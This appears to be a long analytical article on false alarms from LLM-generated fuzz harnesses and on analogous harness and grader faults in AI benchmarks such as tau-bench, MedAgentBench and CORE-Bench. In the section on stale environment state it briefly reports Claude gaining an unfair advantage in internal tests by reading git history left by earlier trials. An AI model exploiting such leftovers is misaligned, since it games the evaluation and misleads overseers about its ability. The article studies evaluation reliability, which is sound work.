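Lyu and colleagues later replayed those 20 mistakes with a newer model, GLM-5.2, in place of DeepSeek V3.2, and it correctly identified the harness as the cause in 14. This is encouraging, but the test contained only harness errors, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 20 out of 20. A fair test would include some of the 102 real bugs too. It would also help to know how many real bugs FuzzAgent discarded, since the published review covers only the candidates it kept.

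### Four tools on the same libraries

Lyu and colleagues ran four of these systems with the same language model and checked the surviving candidates by hand. Each system generated harnesses in five separate rounds, followed by 25 fuzzing trials per library, each lasting a day.

| Tool | Evidence used to filter crashes | Candidates left | Real bugs | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | short trial run | 89 | 5 | 5.6% |
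| PromeFuzz | trace and summaries | 316 | 1 | 0.3% |
| ProteusFuzz | as PromeFuzz | 439 | 4 | 0.9% |
| FuzzAgent | values at run time | 128 | 102 | 79.7% |

FuzzAgent also found every real bug that the other three found. The comparison covered 20 libraries, but PromptFuzz could handle only 16, and PromeFuzz and ProteusFuzz only 17. Without the three libraries that PromeFuzz couldn't handle, FuzzAgent's total drops from 102 to 81, which is still far ahead.

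It is less clear how much of FuzzAgent's lead comes from better triage, because each tool triaged crashes from its own harnesses. FuzzAgent's harnesses were probably better, since it works out the required order of calls and the lifetime of each object before writing them. Measuring triage alone would require giving all four tools the same crashes, for instance by running FuzzAgent's analyser on PromeFuzz's 316 candidates.

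Lyu and colleagues examined why PromeFuzz had been wrong about 315 of those candidates. In 239 cases, the answer depended on the state of objects at run time, which the model was not given. In another 55, the tool had retrieved the wrong background material and left out, for example, the function that constructs the object and so defines the rule. In the remaining 21, the model was given enough evidence but misread it. Missing evidence therefore accounts for 294 of the 315 errors, or 93.3 percent.

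The split is plausible, but the researchers classified the errors themselves, using categories that match the features of their own system. They also did not give PromeFuzz's model the missing evidence to see whether its verdicts changed. FuzzAgent's mistakes suggest that some verdicts would have stayed the same, because eight of its 20 errors were errors of reasoning even though it had run-time values.

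### Why PromeFuzz scored both 90 percent and 0.3 percent

PromeFuzz's developers had reported a much higher precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) than the 0.3 percent Lyu and colleagues measured. Sheng and colleagues collected false-alarm rates from the papers that introduced each tool, and PromeFuzz's was 10.3 percent of 29 crashes, so 26 were real, a precision of 89.7 percent.

Part of the gap may come from counting at different stages. The 316 candidates came straight from the automated pipeline. A set of 29 is small enough that people could have screened it first, although the figures alone do not show whether they did. The choice of language model and the standard for a real bug could also matter. Disputes over that standard changed PromptFuzz's precision by 18 points and SynapseFlow's by 43, so the standard alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 89 points.

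The supply of bugs probably matters more. Let *π* be the share of crashes that are real bugs before triage, *s* the share of real bugs that triage keeps, and *r* the share of harness-induced crashes that it wrongly keeps. Then

precision = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*r*).

Suppose a filter keeps 90 percent of real crashes (*s* = 0.9) and 20 percent of false ones (*r* = 0.2). If half of the crashes are real, its precision is 82 percent. If one in a hundred is real, its precision is 4 percent. Developers had already evaluated PromptFuzz, PromeFuzz and ProteusFuzz on 17 of the 20 libraries in Lyu and colleagues' test. Maintainers have presumably fixed many of the bugs those tools reported, but new harnesses can still contain new mistakes, so a smaller share of crashes is likely to be real. Longer fuzzing also lowers that share, because it gives rare harness mistakes more time to appear.

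Other tools show the same drop. PromptFuzz went from 86 percent in its own paper to 5.6 percent in the later test. Rivalry can't easily explain that, since three of FuzzAgent's five authors also wrote the PromptFuzz paper. For Hopper, an older generator that does not use a language model, Sheng and colleagues quote a false-alarm rate of 51 percent on 51 crashes. When Lin and colleagues tested Hopper on recent versions of 18 libraries, seven of the 2,899 crashes it left for people to examine were real bugs. PromeFuzz's two figures therefore depend on more than the tool itself, and the lower one is probably the better guide for someone about to fuzz a library that others have already fuzzed heavily.

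### Where the 94 percent comes from

Sheng and colleagues quote a figure of 94 percent for false crash reports, which comes from Lin and colleagues' paper on their tool, NEXZZER. A table in Sheng's paper gives NEXZZER's false-alarm rate as 93.96 percent of 7,291 crashes. In Lin's paper, however, that number is the share of crashes that NEXZZER recognised as misuse and removed before anyone had to look at them.

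NEXZZER learns a library's rules by experiment. It changes a sequence of calls, watches whether a crash appears or disappears, and infers which calls depend on which. It then classes a crash as misuse if it fits one of a few patterns, such as a wrong length, a null argument or a missing earlier call. It removed 6,851 crashes in this way and left 440. Lin and colleagues examined those 440 by hand, found that 413 were also misuse, and were left with 27 vulnerabilities. Developers had confirmed 24 of these by the time the paper appeared. The same experiment therefore gives several different rates:

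| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that the tool removed as misuse | 6,851 / 7,291 | 94.0% |
| Misuse among the crashes left for people to check | 413 / 440 | 93.9% |
| Misuse among all crashes | 7,264 / 7,291 | 99.6% |
| Reported vulnerabilities that developers had not confirmed | 3 / 27 | 11.1% |

The first two rates happen to be almost equal, so "94 percent false" is a fair description of what a NEXZZER user would have to check, but not of what maintainers received. The 11 percent is an upper limit on false reports, because developers may still confirm the other three.

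Lin and colleagues also checked the 6,851 discarded crashes by hand and found no real bug among them. Few other researchers have checked their discards so fully. However, the whole analysis took about 90 hours, or some 44 seconds per crash. They explain that most crashes followed recurring patterns, so they must have judged many by type. One of the 413 crashes that the filter did not discard came from the text-recognition library tesseract. The harness had shut down an object and then used it, but the shut-down function had set the object's pointers to null, so the crash did not look like a use of freed memory and matched no rule.

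Other published rates need the same care. CKGFuzzer's developers say that their crash analysis cut manual review by 84.4 percent, by discarding 168 of 199 crashes. Of the 31 it kept, 20 (65 percent) were false. Lin and colleagues give a misuse rate of 47 percent for UTopia, which builds harnesses from a library's unit tests, but they were counting harnesses (294 of 624), and one bad harness can produce any number of crashes. *Liberating Libraries through Automated Fuzz Driver Generation* (Toffalini, Badoux and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 percent of its tool's positives were real and that this doubled the state of the art. The previous best would then have been about 12 percent, but the PromptFuzz paper had already claimed 86 percent, so the two groups were presumably counting different things.

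## Checking the harness before fuzzing starts

Engineers can make triage more effective by finding a harness's mistakes before a long fuzzing campaign begins, so that more of the crashes are real. Sheng and colleagues argue for this in the paper that introduces QuartetFuzz, a harness generator that uses language models. They think a harness should pass a correctness check before anyone believes its crashes. Other generators usually accept a harness if it compiles, calls the target function, increases coverage and survives a trial run of 30 or 60 seconds. Sheng and colleagues consider these tests necessary but too weak, because a harness can pass them all and still break the library's contract.

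### The Four Principles

They define a correct harness by four conditions, which they call the Four Principles.

| Principle | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Logic correctness | The harness has no bugs of its own | It keeps a freed decoder for the next input |
| API protocol compliance | It calls the library in a valid order, with valid arguments and object lifetimes | It frees a picture that a canvas already manages |
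| Security boundary respect | Any crash can also occur through the library's public functions | It calls libpng's internal header function directly |
| Entry point adequacy | The input reaches code worth testing | It sends every byte to a logging function |

The formal condition for logic correctness is the rule described earlier for crashes that depend on leftover state. If every recorded call sequence is harmless when replayed alone, the harness must not crash when it runs them in series. Let *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ be any series of inputs, and let *T*(*b*ᵢ) be the library calls, with their exact arguments, that the harness makes for input *b*ᵢ. Then

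(for every *i*, *T*(*b*ᵢ) does not crash in a fresh process) ⇒ (the harness does not crash on *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ in one process).

The separate replays run with AddressSanitizer alone, and the series runs with both AddressSanitizer and LeakSanitizer. If the separate replays also used LeakSanitizer, a harness that never freed its pictures would fail them, so the "if" part would be false and the harness would satisfy the condition automatically.

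A harness can also satisfy the formal condition while passing bad arguments. The libaom harness, for example, passed colour planes that were too small, but it would satisfy the condition because a replay with the same planes would crash by itself. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the condition misses faults passed on through arguments, and they rely on separate checks of the source code to catch them.

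Protocol compliance means that, for each library function, the harness's recorded calls related to that function form a sequence the library allows. Related calls include those that set up the library, create the function's arguments and release its results. A harness that looks up an address with c-ares but skips `ares_library_init` violates this condition even if nothing crashes.

For entry point adequacy, QuartetFuzz uses the call graph, a map of which functions call which others. The chosen function must lead to the code under test and to operations that can corrupt memory. QuartetFuzz gives it a danger score:

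danger(*f*) = Σ unsafe(*g*) / *d*(*f*, *g*).

The sum covers every function *g* within 20 calls of *f*. Here unsafe(*g*) is the number of pointer and memory operations in *g*, and *d* is the number of calls from *f* to *g*. If *f* calls a function with six such operations, and another function with nine is three calls away, the score is 6/1 + 9/3 = 9. A score of zero means the target isn't worth fuzzing.

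### Attacking the harness

No program can decide these conditions exactly from source code. The condition for logic correctness covers every possible series of inputs, and a replay isn't well defined when an argument depends on the harness's own state. The allowed call sequences are only partly known, because library authors don't document all of them. To prove that a crash violates the security boundary, someone would have to show that no harness using only public functions could trigger it.

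Sheng and colleagues therefore replace the conditions for logic and protocol with 16 narrower checks, eight for each. These include whether every exit path releases its memory, whether the harness rejects inputs that are too short, and whether it handles every return code. QuartetFuzz checks the boundary and the entry point by searching the call graph, and uses a language model's judgement where the graph is missing or inconclusive.

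Before QuartetFuzz writes a harness, one agent reads the library's headers, tests and existing callers and writes a report on how the library must be called, with a file and line number for each rule. For ICU, a library for international text, the report covered creating and destroying an object that converts text between scripts. Destroying the object frees five pointers, but if its construction ends early, those pointers have never been set. A harness based on this report triggered the resulting memory error, and ICU's developers fixed the bug.

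After the harness compiles, a second agent reads it, picks the checks that the code seems most likely to fail, and writes an input to trigger each failure. Sheng and colleagues call this adversarial probing. For the earlier sketch that passed raw bytes to `image_set_title`, a good probe would be an input with no zero byte. QuartetFuzz can run the input with sanitizers on, or use a debugger to see whether the input reaches the target function. Probes can test 12 of the 16 checks. The other four require reading the source or the call graph, for example to notice that the harness contains its own copy of a library function.

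When a probe causes a crash, the agent decides whether the harness or the library is at fault. If the harness is at fault, the agent rewrites it and tries again. A harness that passes the probes must also get through a ten-minute fuzzing run, so the "check before fuzzing" still includes some fuzzing and triage.

In an experiment with 100 fuzzing targets, QuartetFuzz produced 96 harnesses that exercised library code, and it used 362 probes on them. Without probing, it produced 84. The other 12 compiled and ran but never reached their targets. This is good evidence that probing finds harnesses that test nothing. The experiment did not measure how many false alarms probing prevents, because it compared coverage and working harnesses, not the causes of crashes. Another weakness is that one agent writes the harness, chooses the attacks and judges the crashes, so a single misunderstanding of the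 library's rules could survive all three steps.

### The audit of 586 production harnesses

To find out whether the checks detect real defects, Sheng and colleagues applied the logic and protocol checks to 586 harnesses from 70 popular, actively maintained C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz. According to FuzzingBrain, maintainers or senior contributors had written most of these harnesses, which had been running for years. An agent examined each harness, repaired any fault it found, and fuzzed the old and new versions for 60 seconds each. The audit cost about $720.

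The agent found 53 violations in 28 projects, about one for every 11 harnesses. Maintainers confirmed 45 of them and had fixed 35 by the time the paper appeared. Fourteen had been producing false crashes.

FuzzingBrain judges the principles by the maintainers' response, reasoning that if maintainers want the flagged harnesses repaired, the principles describe real problems. The principles do well on that test, with 45 complaints confirmed and only one other withdrawn. But the test gives little information about the faults that the checks missed. The agent also abandoned a complaint if five attempted repairs all reduced coverage. A correct repair can reduce coverage, because misuse sometimes reaches error-handling code that proper use does not, so this rule may have discarded some real faults.

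Mutation testing would measure how many faults a checker misses. Engineers plant known faults and see whether the checker notices them. The researchers have released 100 harnesses that they consider correct, which would be a good place to plant the faults. Without planted faults, the set can't test how well a checker finds mistakes, because a checker that approved everything would get a perfect score.

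### Harnesses that hide bugs

Only 14 of the 53 violations caused false crashes. Many of the others kept the fuzzer from reaching code it was supposed to test. One harness for HarfBuzz, a library that lays out text, read the bytes of a pointer to the input instead of the input itself. A one-character correction increased line coverage 29-fold. A harness for the drawing library cairo called two PDF-only functions on an ordinary image. This put the image into an error state, so the painting function the harness was meant to test returned without doing anything.

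The 14 to 39 split probably understates how often harness mistakes cause crashes. Maintainers notice crashes, so they are likely to have repaired many of the harnesses with such mistakes long before the audit. A harness that tests nothing but doesn't crash can stay in production for years.

In two cases, repairing the harness exposed a bug in the library. The better known one involves OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Its "provider" harness picks an encryption method, called a cipher, and encrypts a short text with settings taken from the fuzzer's input. In the version that OpenSSL used before the repair, the important lines were, in simplified form:

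```c
ctx = EVP_CIPHER_CTX_new();                       // no cipher chosen yet
if (!EVP_CIPHER_CTX_set_params(ctx, param))       // wrong: settings first
  return 0;                                       // the harness stops here
if (!EVP_EncryptInit_ex2(ctx, cipher, key, iv, NULL))
  return 0;
EVP_EncryptUpdate(ctx, ...);                      // never runs
```

The harness tried to change the settings of a cipher that it had not yet chosen. The call failed, and the harness returned early, as a well-behaved harness should when a call fails. The current version from OpenSSL chooses the cipher first. Without the error checks, the order is now:

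```c
EVP_EncryptInit_ex2(ctx, cipher, ...);    // choose the cipher
EVP_CIPHER_CTX_set_params(ctx, param);    // then change its settings
EVP_EncryptUpdate(ctx, ...);              // encryption now runs
```

With the call order corrected, the fuzzer found within seconds that OpenSSL's code for DES, an old cipher, read past the end of a buffer on the stack. OpenSSL has since fixed the bug, which was more than 25 years old. FuzzingBrain says the call-order error hid the bug for a quarter of a century, but Ammann (2024), in *Add provider fuzzer*, added the harness to OpenSSL on 24 May 2024, so the error can explain only about the last two years. Before then, the bug must have stayed hidden because no other test had found it.

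The repair could easily have introduced another harness mistake. The old harness used a 16-byte key for every cipher, while the new one allocates a key of the length each cipher needs. If someone had only swapped the two calls, triple DES, which takes a 24-byte key, could have read past the end of the harness's array. A sanitizer would have reported that too as a stack over-read inside OpenSSL, although the harness would have been at fault.

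The other hidden bug was in tidy-html5, which cleans up web pages. The harness left out a required call to `tidyCleanAndRepair`, and when Sheng and colleagues added it, LeakSanitizer found a memory leak in the library. In both cases the fuzzer had reported no problem because it had never run the faulty code. A run without crashes is therefore weak evidence that a library is free of bugs, unless someone has checked which parts of the library the harness runs.

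### The deployment and the 4.8 percent

Sheng and colleagues then used QuartetFuzz to look for new bugs in 23 projects, with five targets in each. The probes and ten-minute trials produced 81 crashes. QuartetFuzz attributed 44 to the harness, which it repaired, and the researchers reported the other 37 as library bugs. They also reran 14 harnesses that had found nothing, using sample inputs designed for them, and found five more bugs. Of the 42 reported bugs, maintainers fixed 20, confirmed another nine, rejected two and had not decided on 11.

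The paper gives a false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent, which is two out of 42. This counts every undecided report as correct. Other ways of counting give different rates:

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected reports among all reports | 2 / 42 | 4.8% |
| Rejected reports among decided reports | 2 / 31 | 6.5% |
| False reports if maintainers reject all 11 undecided ones | 13 / 42 | 31.0% |
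| Crashes that QuartetFuzz attributed to the harness | 44 / 81 | 54.3% |

The 6.5 percent is the fairest single figure, though 31 reports are too few for a precise estimate. If the reports were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 21 percent. Most of the 31 also came from friendly projects. Twelve of the 23 projects had agreed to collaborate or were included at the request of the researchers' sponsor, and those 12 decided all 24 reports they received. The other 11 had decided only seven of 18, and rejected none. Sheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to slow replies, which is plausible.

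FuzzingBrain also gives results from a separate run on Chromium and the libraries it depends on. Maintainers had accepted 16 of the 30 reports and returned three as false, which is 16 percent of the 19 they had decided. The team had already dropped 52 other candidates during its own review. These numbers are also small, but 4.8 percent seems optimistic for a new set of projects.

Harness errors caused more than half of the 81 crashes, even though QuartetFuzz had researched each library's rules and reviewed its own code before it ran anything. The low false-alarm rate among reports therefore depends on the probes and triage as well as on careful harness writing. That rate isn't comparable with the raw-crash rates the paper lists beside it, because the reports had already passed triage.

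### Trust and the limits of the method

Sheng and colleagues write that the gap between their definitions and their checks reduces certainty in their claims, and they call the framework "a starting definition, not a final proof". They did not use the Four Principles to score QuartetFuzz against other generators, because they have no fully deterministic way to check the principles. Their definitions assume that a program behaves the same way each time it runs, which excludes crashes that depend on timing. The tool that builds the call graph fails on some C++ projects. Most of the experiments began without sample inputs, so the fuzzer had little chance of reaching code that needs a valid image or web request.

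Some judgements still need a person. FuzzingBrain reports that when a general-purpose language model with no knowledge of a project is asked whether a harness may call an internal function, it gives a different reason each time and tends to reject anything that looks internal. A senior reviewer therefore decides the borderline cases.

The researchers published the framework anyway because of what they heard from maintainers. Of the 50 OSS-Fuzz projects they contacted about AI-generated harnesses, 24 percent were receptive and 10 percent refused. Another 58 percent did not reply, so the evidence comes from about 21 projects, and maintainers with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Their complaint about false reports is still easy to understand, since a false report takes seconds to generate, but someone has to read the trace, reproduce the crash and study the source to reject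 it.

Some maintainers did more than accept the reports. OpenSSL adopted QuartetFuzz's rewrite of another OpenSSL harness, and the rewrite reached 2.6 times as many branches as the original. The developers of PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, added the crashing inputs to their permanent tests, so they can check for the same bugs without the harness.

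## The case that AI evaluations have the same problem

The reasoning about crashes in C libraries also applies to AI evaluations. If an evaluation harness works correctly, and a model is able to do a task and tries to, the attempt should pass, apart from some bad luck in the model's sampling. When an attempt fails, the fault lies with the model, the harness, or both, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. Someone reading a leaderboard will naturally attribute the failure to the model.

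Several groups have found harness faults of this kind. The table pairs the parts of an evaluation with those of a fuzzing run. These pairings are an inference from the research on both.

| In fuzzing | In AI evaluation | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Model | Loosely: a library has a contract and a model does not |
| Fuzz harness | Evaluation harness | Closely, but the evaluation harness also grades |
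| Sanitizer | Grader | Loosely: the grader's own rules may be wrong |
| API contract | Task specification | Closely in content, but here the model has to comply |
| Lifecycle error | Stale or misread environment state | Almost exactly |

### Where the parts match

One crash under a correct harness proves that a library has a bug, but one failed attempt at a task shows only that the model failed that time, because nobody promises that a model will succeed at a given task.

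Fuzz harnesses and AI evaluation harnesses both turn a test case into something the system can accept, and both should start each test from a clean state. An evaluation harness also has to extract the model's answer and compute a score, which gives it more ways to go wrong. Zhao and colleagues classified 16,560 issues that users and developers had filed for 57 evaluation harnesses. Errors in algorithms, such as wrong scoring formulas, made up 8.3 percent of all issues but 25.9 percent of those at the scoring stage. These errors tend to produce a plausible number and no error message, so they are probably underreported.

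A grader's own rules can be wrong, as they were in one of Zhao's examples, a metric called `mean_iou` in Hugging Face's Evaluate library. The metric should measure how well the region that a model marks in a picture matches the true region. Let *TP* be the number of pixels in both regions, *FP* the number only in the model's region, and *FN* the number only in the true one. The correct formula and the one in the code were:

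intersection over union = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

what the code computed = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

Suppose the true object covers 100 pixels and the model marks all 1,000 pixels in the picture. The correct score for that object is 0.1, but the code would give 1. A model that marks far too much would score very well, and nothing would crash. A user discovered the fault when checking the results against another implementation.

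A task specification is similar in content to an API contract, but the obligation is reversed. A fuzz harness has to obey the library's contract, whereas an evaluation harness sets the terms that the model has to obey. The typical fault is therefore a grader that applies different terms from the ones the model received. Anthropic describes a case from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In some of METR's tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that aimed for the stated score lost marks and did worse than models that ignored it, so a tendency to follow instructions looked like a lack of ability.

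### Tools that do not do what they say

Agent benchmarks also contain contracts in the ordinary programming sense, because each tool the agent calls has a description. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the descriptions of 34 tools in four benchmarks with the code behind them and confirmed seven defects. One was in a τ²-bench tool that adds data to a customer's phone plan. Its description says the phone line must be active, but someone had commented out the code that checks this. When the researchers called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 GB, created an $80 bill and reported success.

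People who make this case consider MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records, the clearest example. When an agent asks to change a record, the harness checks that the request is well formed and replies that it was executed successfully, but doesn't change the record. The benchmark's paper documents this as a deliberate simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader then checks only the request. A careful agent that reads the record back would find the old values. If it then tried again or reported a failure, it might look confused even though it was right.

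Every simulation needs some simplifications, and Bellibatlu and colleagues have a sensible rule for separating acceptable ones from such faults. They treat a simplification as harmless if the interface discloses it to the agent. Similarly, in fuzzing, a crash counts as misuse if the documentation warned the caller.

Their audit shows that these faults exist, but provides less evidence of how far they distort published scores. No reference solution in τ²-bench reaches either of the two defects they found there. To show that the phone-plan defect could matter, they had to construct 1,120 action sequences that trigger it. On those sequences, the evaluator rewarded the faulty tool and failed a repaired one. In 29 of the 33 cases where their checker missed a planted defect, it had a rule that covered the defect but no test input that exposed it, which is a familiar weakness in fuzzing.

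### A grader that left the right answer behind

Lifecycle errors and stale environment state are the closest match in the table. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a log of code changes) left behind by earlier trials. Chen traced a more damaging case in τ-bench.

To find out what the database should contain at the end of an attempt, τ-bench's reward function resets it and carries out the reference solution. This sketch follows Chen's description:

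```python
def calculate_reward(env):
    agent_state = fingerprint(env.database)     # what the agent left
    env.database = original_database()          # reset
    for action in env.task.reference_actions:
        env.step(action)                        # carry out the right answer
    right_state = fingerprint(env.database)
    return agent_state == right_state           # database never put back
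```

(The real function also checks that the agent's replies contain certain required outputs.) The first verdict is sound because the function records the agent's state before the reset. But afterwards the environment holds the reference solution, so a program that grades the environment again will compare that solution with itself.

τ-bench's own runner uses only the first verdict, so this mechanism does not affect its scores. Chen's harness, however, graded each attempt separately after the session had ended. An agent that did nothing except say goodbye passed the database check.

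In fuzzing terms, Chen's harness misused an API. It read an object after another function had changed it, much as a fuzz harness might use a decoder that the library has already released. This broke no written rule, since nothing specifies who may read the environment and when. GitHub users had already reported the reward function's side effects. One of them noticed that the function also appends the reference actions to the record of what the agent did. In a public archive of 2,334 airline attempts, that user found 58 records that listed the complete correct sequence of tool calls although the agent had made none.

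Chen ran four agents on 30 retail tasks, varying the simulated customer and its language, for a total of 4,320 attempts. The models' provider offers no way to reproduce a run exactly, so Chen replayed each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the result with the reference state. Sheng and colleagues base their rule about leftover state on the same idea. All 33,402 tool responses from the replay matched the originals character for character, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful.

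Correcting the labels lowered the success rate from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. 1,244 attempts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. Under the corrected labels, 1,491 attempts had failed, so the faulty grading had passed 83 percent of them. In the earlier notation for grading errors, *f* was 0 and *g* was 0.83.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
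|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

The correction changed the agents' scores by different amounts, so the fault had distorted the comparison as well as the scores. It mostly hid a difference rather than reversing one. DeepSeek originally led by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus was almost 9 points ahead of it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 16. The two leading Qwen models are still too close to separate. A likely reason for the original near-tie is that agents could hardly fail the database check, so the check for required outputs decided most of the scores.

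This is strong evidence that a harness fault can be mistaken for model ability, because Chen identified the mechanism, reproduced it and undid its effect. It is weaker evidence of how common such faults are, because it involves one researcher's harness. The fault also produced false passes, whereas API misuse in fuzzing makes correct code look broken.

### Planting faults in the grader

Chen argues that such faults survive because a test oracle is "exercised by every test run and tested by none". Errors are detected by the oracle, so an error in the oracle itself goes undetected. Fuzz harnesses are in much the same position. The cairo harness that painted nothing ran repeatedly on OSS-Fuzz, but those runs were tests of cairo and didn't check the harness.

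Chen proposes a remedy that was missing from the evaluation of the Four Principles, mutation testing. Chen wrote eight checks for graders and tried them on seven classes of planted fault. For each class, the table lists one check that catches it.

| Planted fault | A check that catches it |
|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | Grading must not change the state it grades |
| Restores the database only if grading succeeds | If grading breaks off, it must restore the state and report the error |
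| Restores the database but not the record of actions | Grading twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state |
| Gives verdicts that depend on the order of grading | Order must make no difference |
| Passes everything | An attempt that does nothing must fail |
| Ignores the database | An attempt that only says the right words must fail |
| Accepts only one spelling of an answer | An accepted alternative must pass |

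The first four checks in the table concern state. A fifth check, which would have caught the τ-bench fault, requires that the agent's work still be in the environment after the session ends. The others are tests with known answers. One covers both an attempt in which the agent does nothing and an attempt in which it only says the right words. The eighth requires the reference solution to pass.

Chen made 21 faulty versions of the grader from these seven classes and applied each to three targets, which were τ-bench's retail and airline domains and a small synthetic benchmark written for the purpose. In six of the 63 combinations, separate probes could not distinguish the altered grader from the original. The checks caught 54 of the other 57 and raised no alarm on the repaired grader with no planted fault. A simpler set of checks caught 34 of the 57. The most obvious test, grading the same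 attempt twice and comparing only the verdicts, caught none.

All three misses came from the same faulty version, a grader that suppresses its own errors. The check for interrupted grading relies on a visible error, so it recorded "not applicable" when none appeared. The same thing could happen in fuzzing if a harness caught a library's errors and returned normally, since the fuzzer would have nothing to report.

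The 95 percent detection rate calls for some caution because Chen devised both the faults and the checks. Chen also warns that the rate does not apply to unknown faults. The retail and airline domains share grading code, so the three targets are effectively two programs. Every check missed one real weakness in τ-bench, whose grader accepts a required number if it appears inside a longer one. An agent that should say 54 can therefore pass by saying 540. The corrected success rate of 65.5 percent still includes this leniency, so it may be slightly high.

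Known-answer checks also depend on test cases whose answers are certain. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) discusses this for models that grade answers. To test such a judge, researchers need answers they know to be bad. If they make one by mechanically altering a good answer, a program can confirm the alteration. But if they ask another model to write a fluent wrong answer and the result is short, a person has to read it, because no simple program can distinguish a genuine wrong answer from one that broke off early.

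Chen also tried the method on AppWorld, an agent benchmark with independently written code, but it did not transfer. A harness needs the correct final state to test whether the reference solution passes. AppWorld constructs that state only inside its own run loop, and Chen could not rebuild it from the recorded calls. Three of the 21 held-out tasks seemed usable, but they were false positives caused by the same problem. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld.

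The failure limits how widely anyone can apply the checks today, though it doesn't show whether AppWorld's grader is correct. Sheng and colleagues could audit fuzz harnesses from 70 projects partly because libFuzzer harnesses share one simple interface. Agent benchmarks seem to have no common interface, so an auditor may have to write new code for each one or ask its developers to expose the reference state.

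### Harness faults that looked like model traits

The fault Chen described made agents look more capable than they were. Other faults have made models look less knowledgeable than they were, or made two models look equally good when they weren't.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a scoring fault that made the choice of scaffold appear to strongly affect what a model can recall. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions about facts in two agent frameworks, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and found a gap of 48 percentage points between the scores. Replies were typically a single letter with CrewAI but averaged 765 characters with the OpenAI Agents SDK. When the scoring code could not find an answer in the expected form, it accepted any standalone capital letter as the answer. A long reply could easily contain the word "I", which the code would count as option I.

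After the researchers restricted the code to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points. Some of the remaining gap may still be an artefact, because the word "A" at the start of a sentence also fits the narrower rule. The researchers found the fault by reading the raw replies. They had also run a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many reasonable choices to see whether the result holds, but it did not reveal the fault, presumably because the faulty code was not among the choices it varied.

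Zhao and colleagues give two examples from LM Eval, a widely used evaluation harness. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 or 0.070 depending on which of two programs LM Eval used to run it. The two programs handled the model's text in incompatible ways. Someone who saw only the lower score would conclude that the model knew hardly any trivia. In the other example, a scoring fault gave Llama-3.1-8B nearly perfect marks on a whole group of summarisation tasks, and it went unnoticed until a user compared the marks with published results.

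Anthropic reports a similar case with CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95 percent. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed to the 53-point rise, so the grader's faults account for at most 53 points.

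Harness faults can also change how models rank. *HealthCraft* (2026), which describes a test environment for emergency medicine, withdrew the results of an earlier version after its developers found six faults. When they regraded the old attempts with the repaired evaluator, 611 verdicts on individual criteria changed, 602 of them from satisfied to unsatisfied. The developers concluded that the original ranking was at least partly an artefact. They made all six repairs together and did not measure the effect of each. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a scoring fault favoured a model with 600 million parameters about twice as much as one with a billion, and produced a tie that disappeared after the repair.

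Even when the code has no mistakes, the computer that runs the test can affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared setups with different computing resources on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced setups, more than the gap that often separates the leading models.

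These accounts show that the harness can produce differences large enough to look like important facts about a model. Most of them come from people who found and corrected their own mistakes, so we can't tell from them how often such mistakes go unnoticed.

Developers can also make the opposite error and suspect a harness that is working properly. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores become outdated, describes a harness for comparing AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. Because of a mismatch between two of its components, the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Later, the agents' results kept stopping at 90.5 percent of the best known score, and the developers suspected another fault in the harness. The actual cause was that the language model kept choosing the same embedding model, a component that turns text into numbers, which could not produce a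 higher score.

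## The case that the comparison breaks down

Evaluation harnesses can fail in ways fuzzing engineers would recognise, but four differences between fuzzing and AI evaluation might make the comparison misleading. Few researchers have stated these objections directly, so the objections and replies are mostly inferences from what researchers have measured.

### A crash is one event and a score is an average

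A fuzzer saves the input that caused a crash, so an engineer can replay it and usually trace the crash to the line of code responsible. A benchmark score averages hundreds of attempts, any of which might go differently if repeated. A harness fault may move this average by only a point or two, which is easy to miss.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, using three models and two scaffolds. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they looked at. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) adds that runs in this study diverged within the first few percent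 of their text. Detecting a 2-point improvement took about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about 36, because averaging *n* runs reduces the noise only by a factor of √*n*.

Suppose a grader starts rejecting every correct answer on five of the 500 tasks. An agent loses at most one percentage point, so someone comparing scores from before and after the change would need about 36 runs to notice. If the fault was there from the beginning, more runs would not help, because every run would contain the same error.

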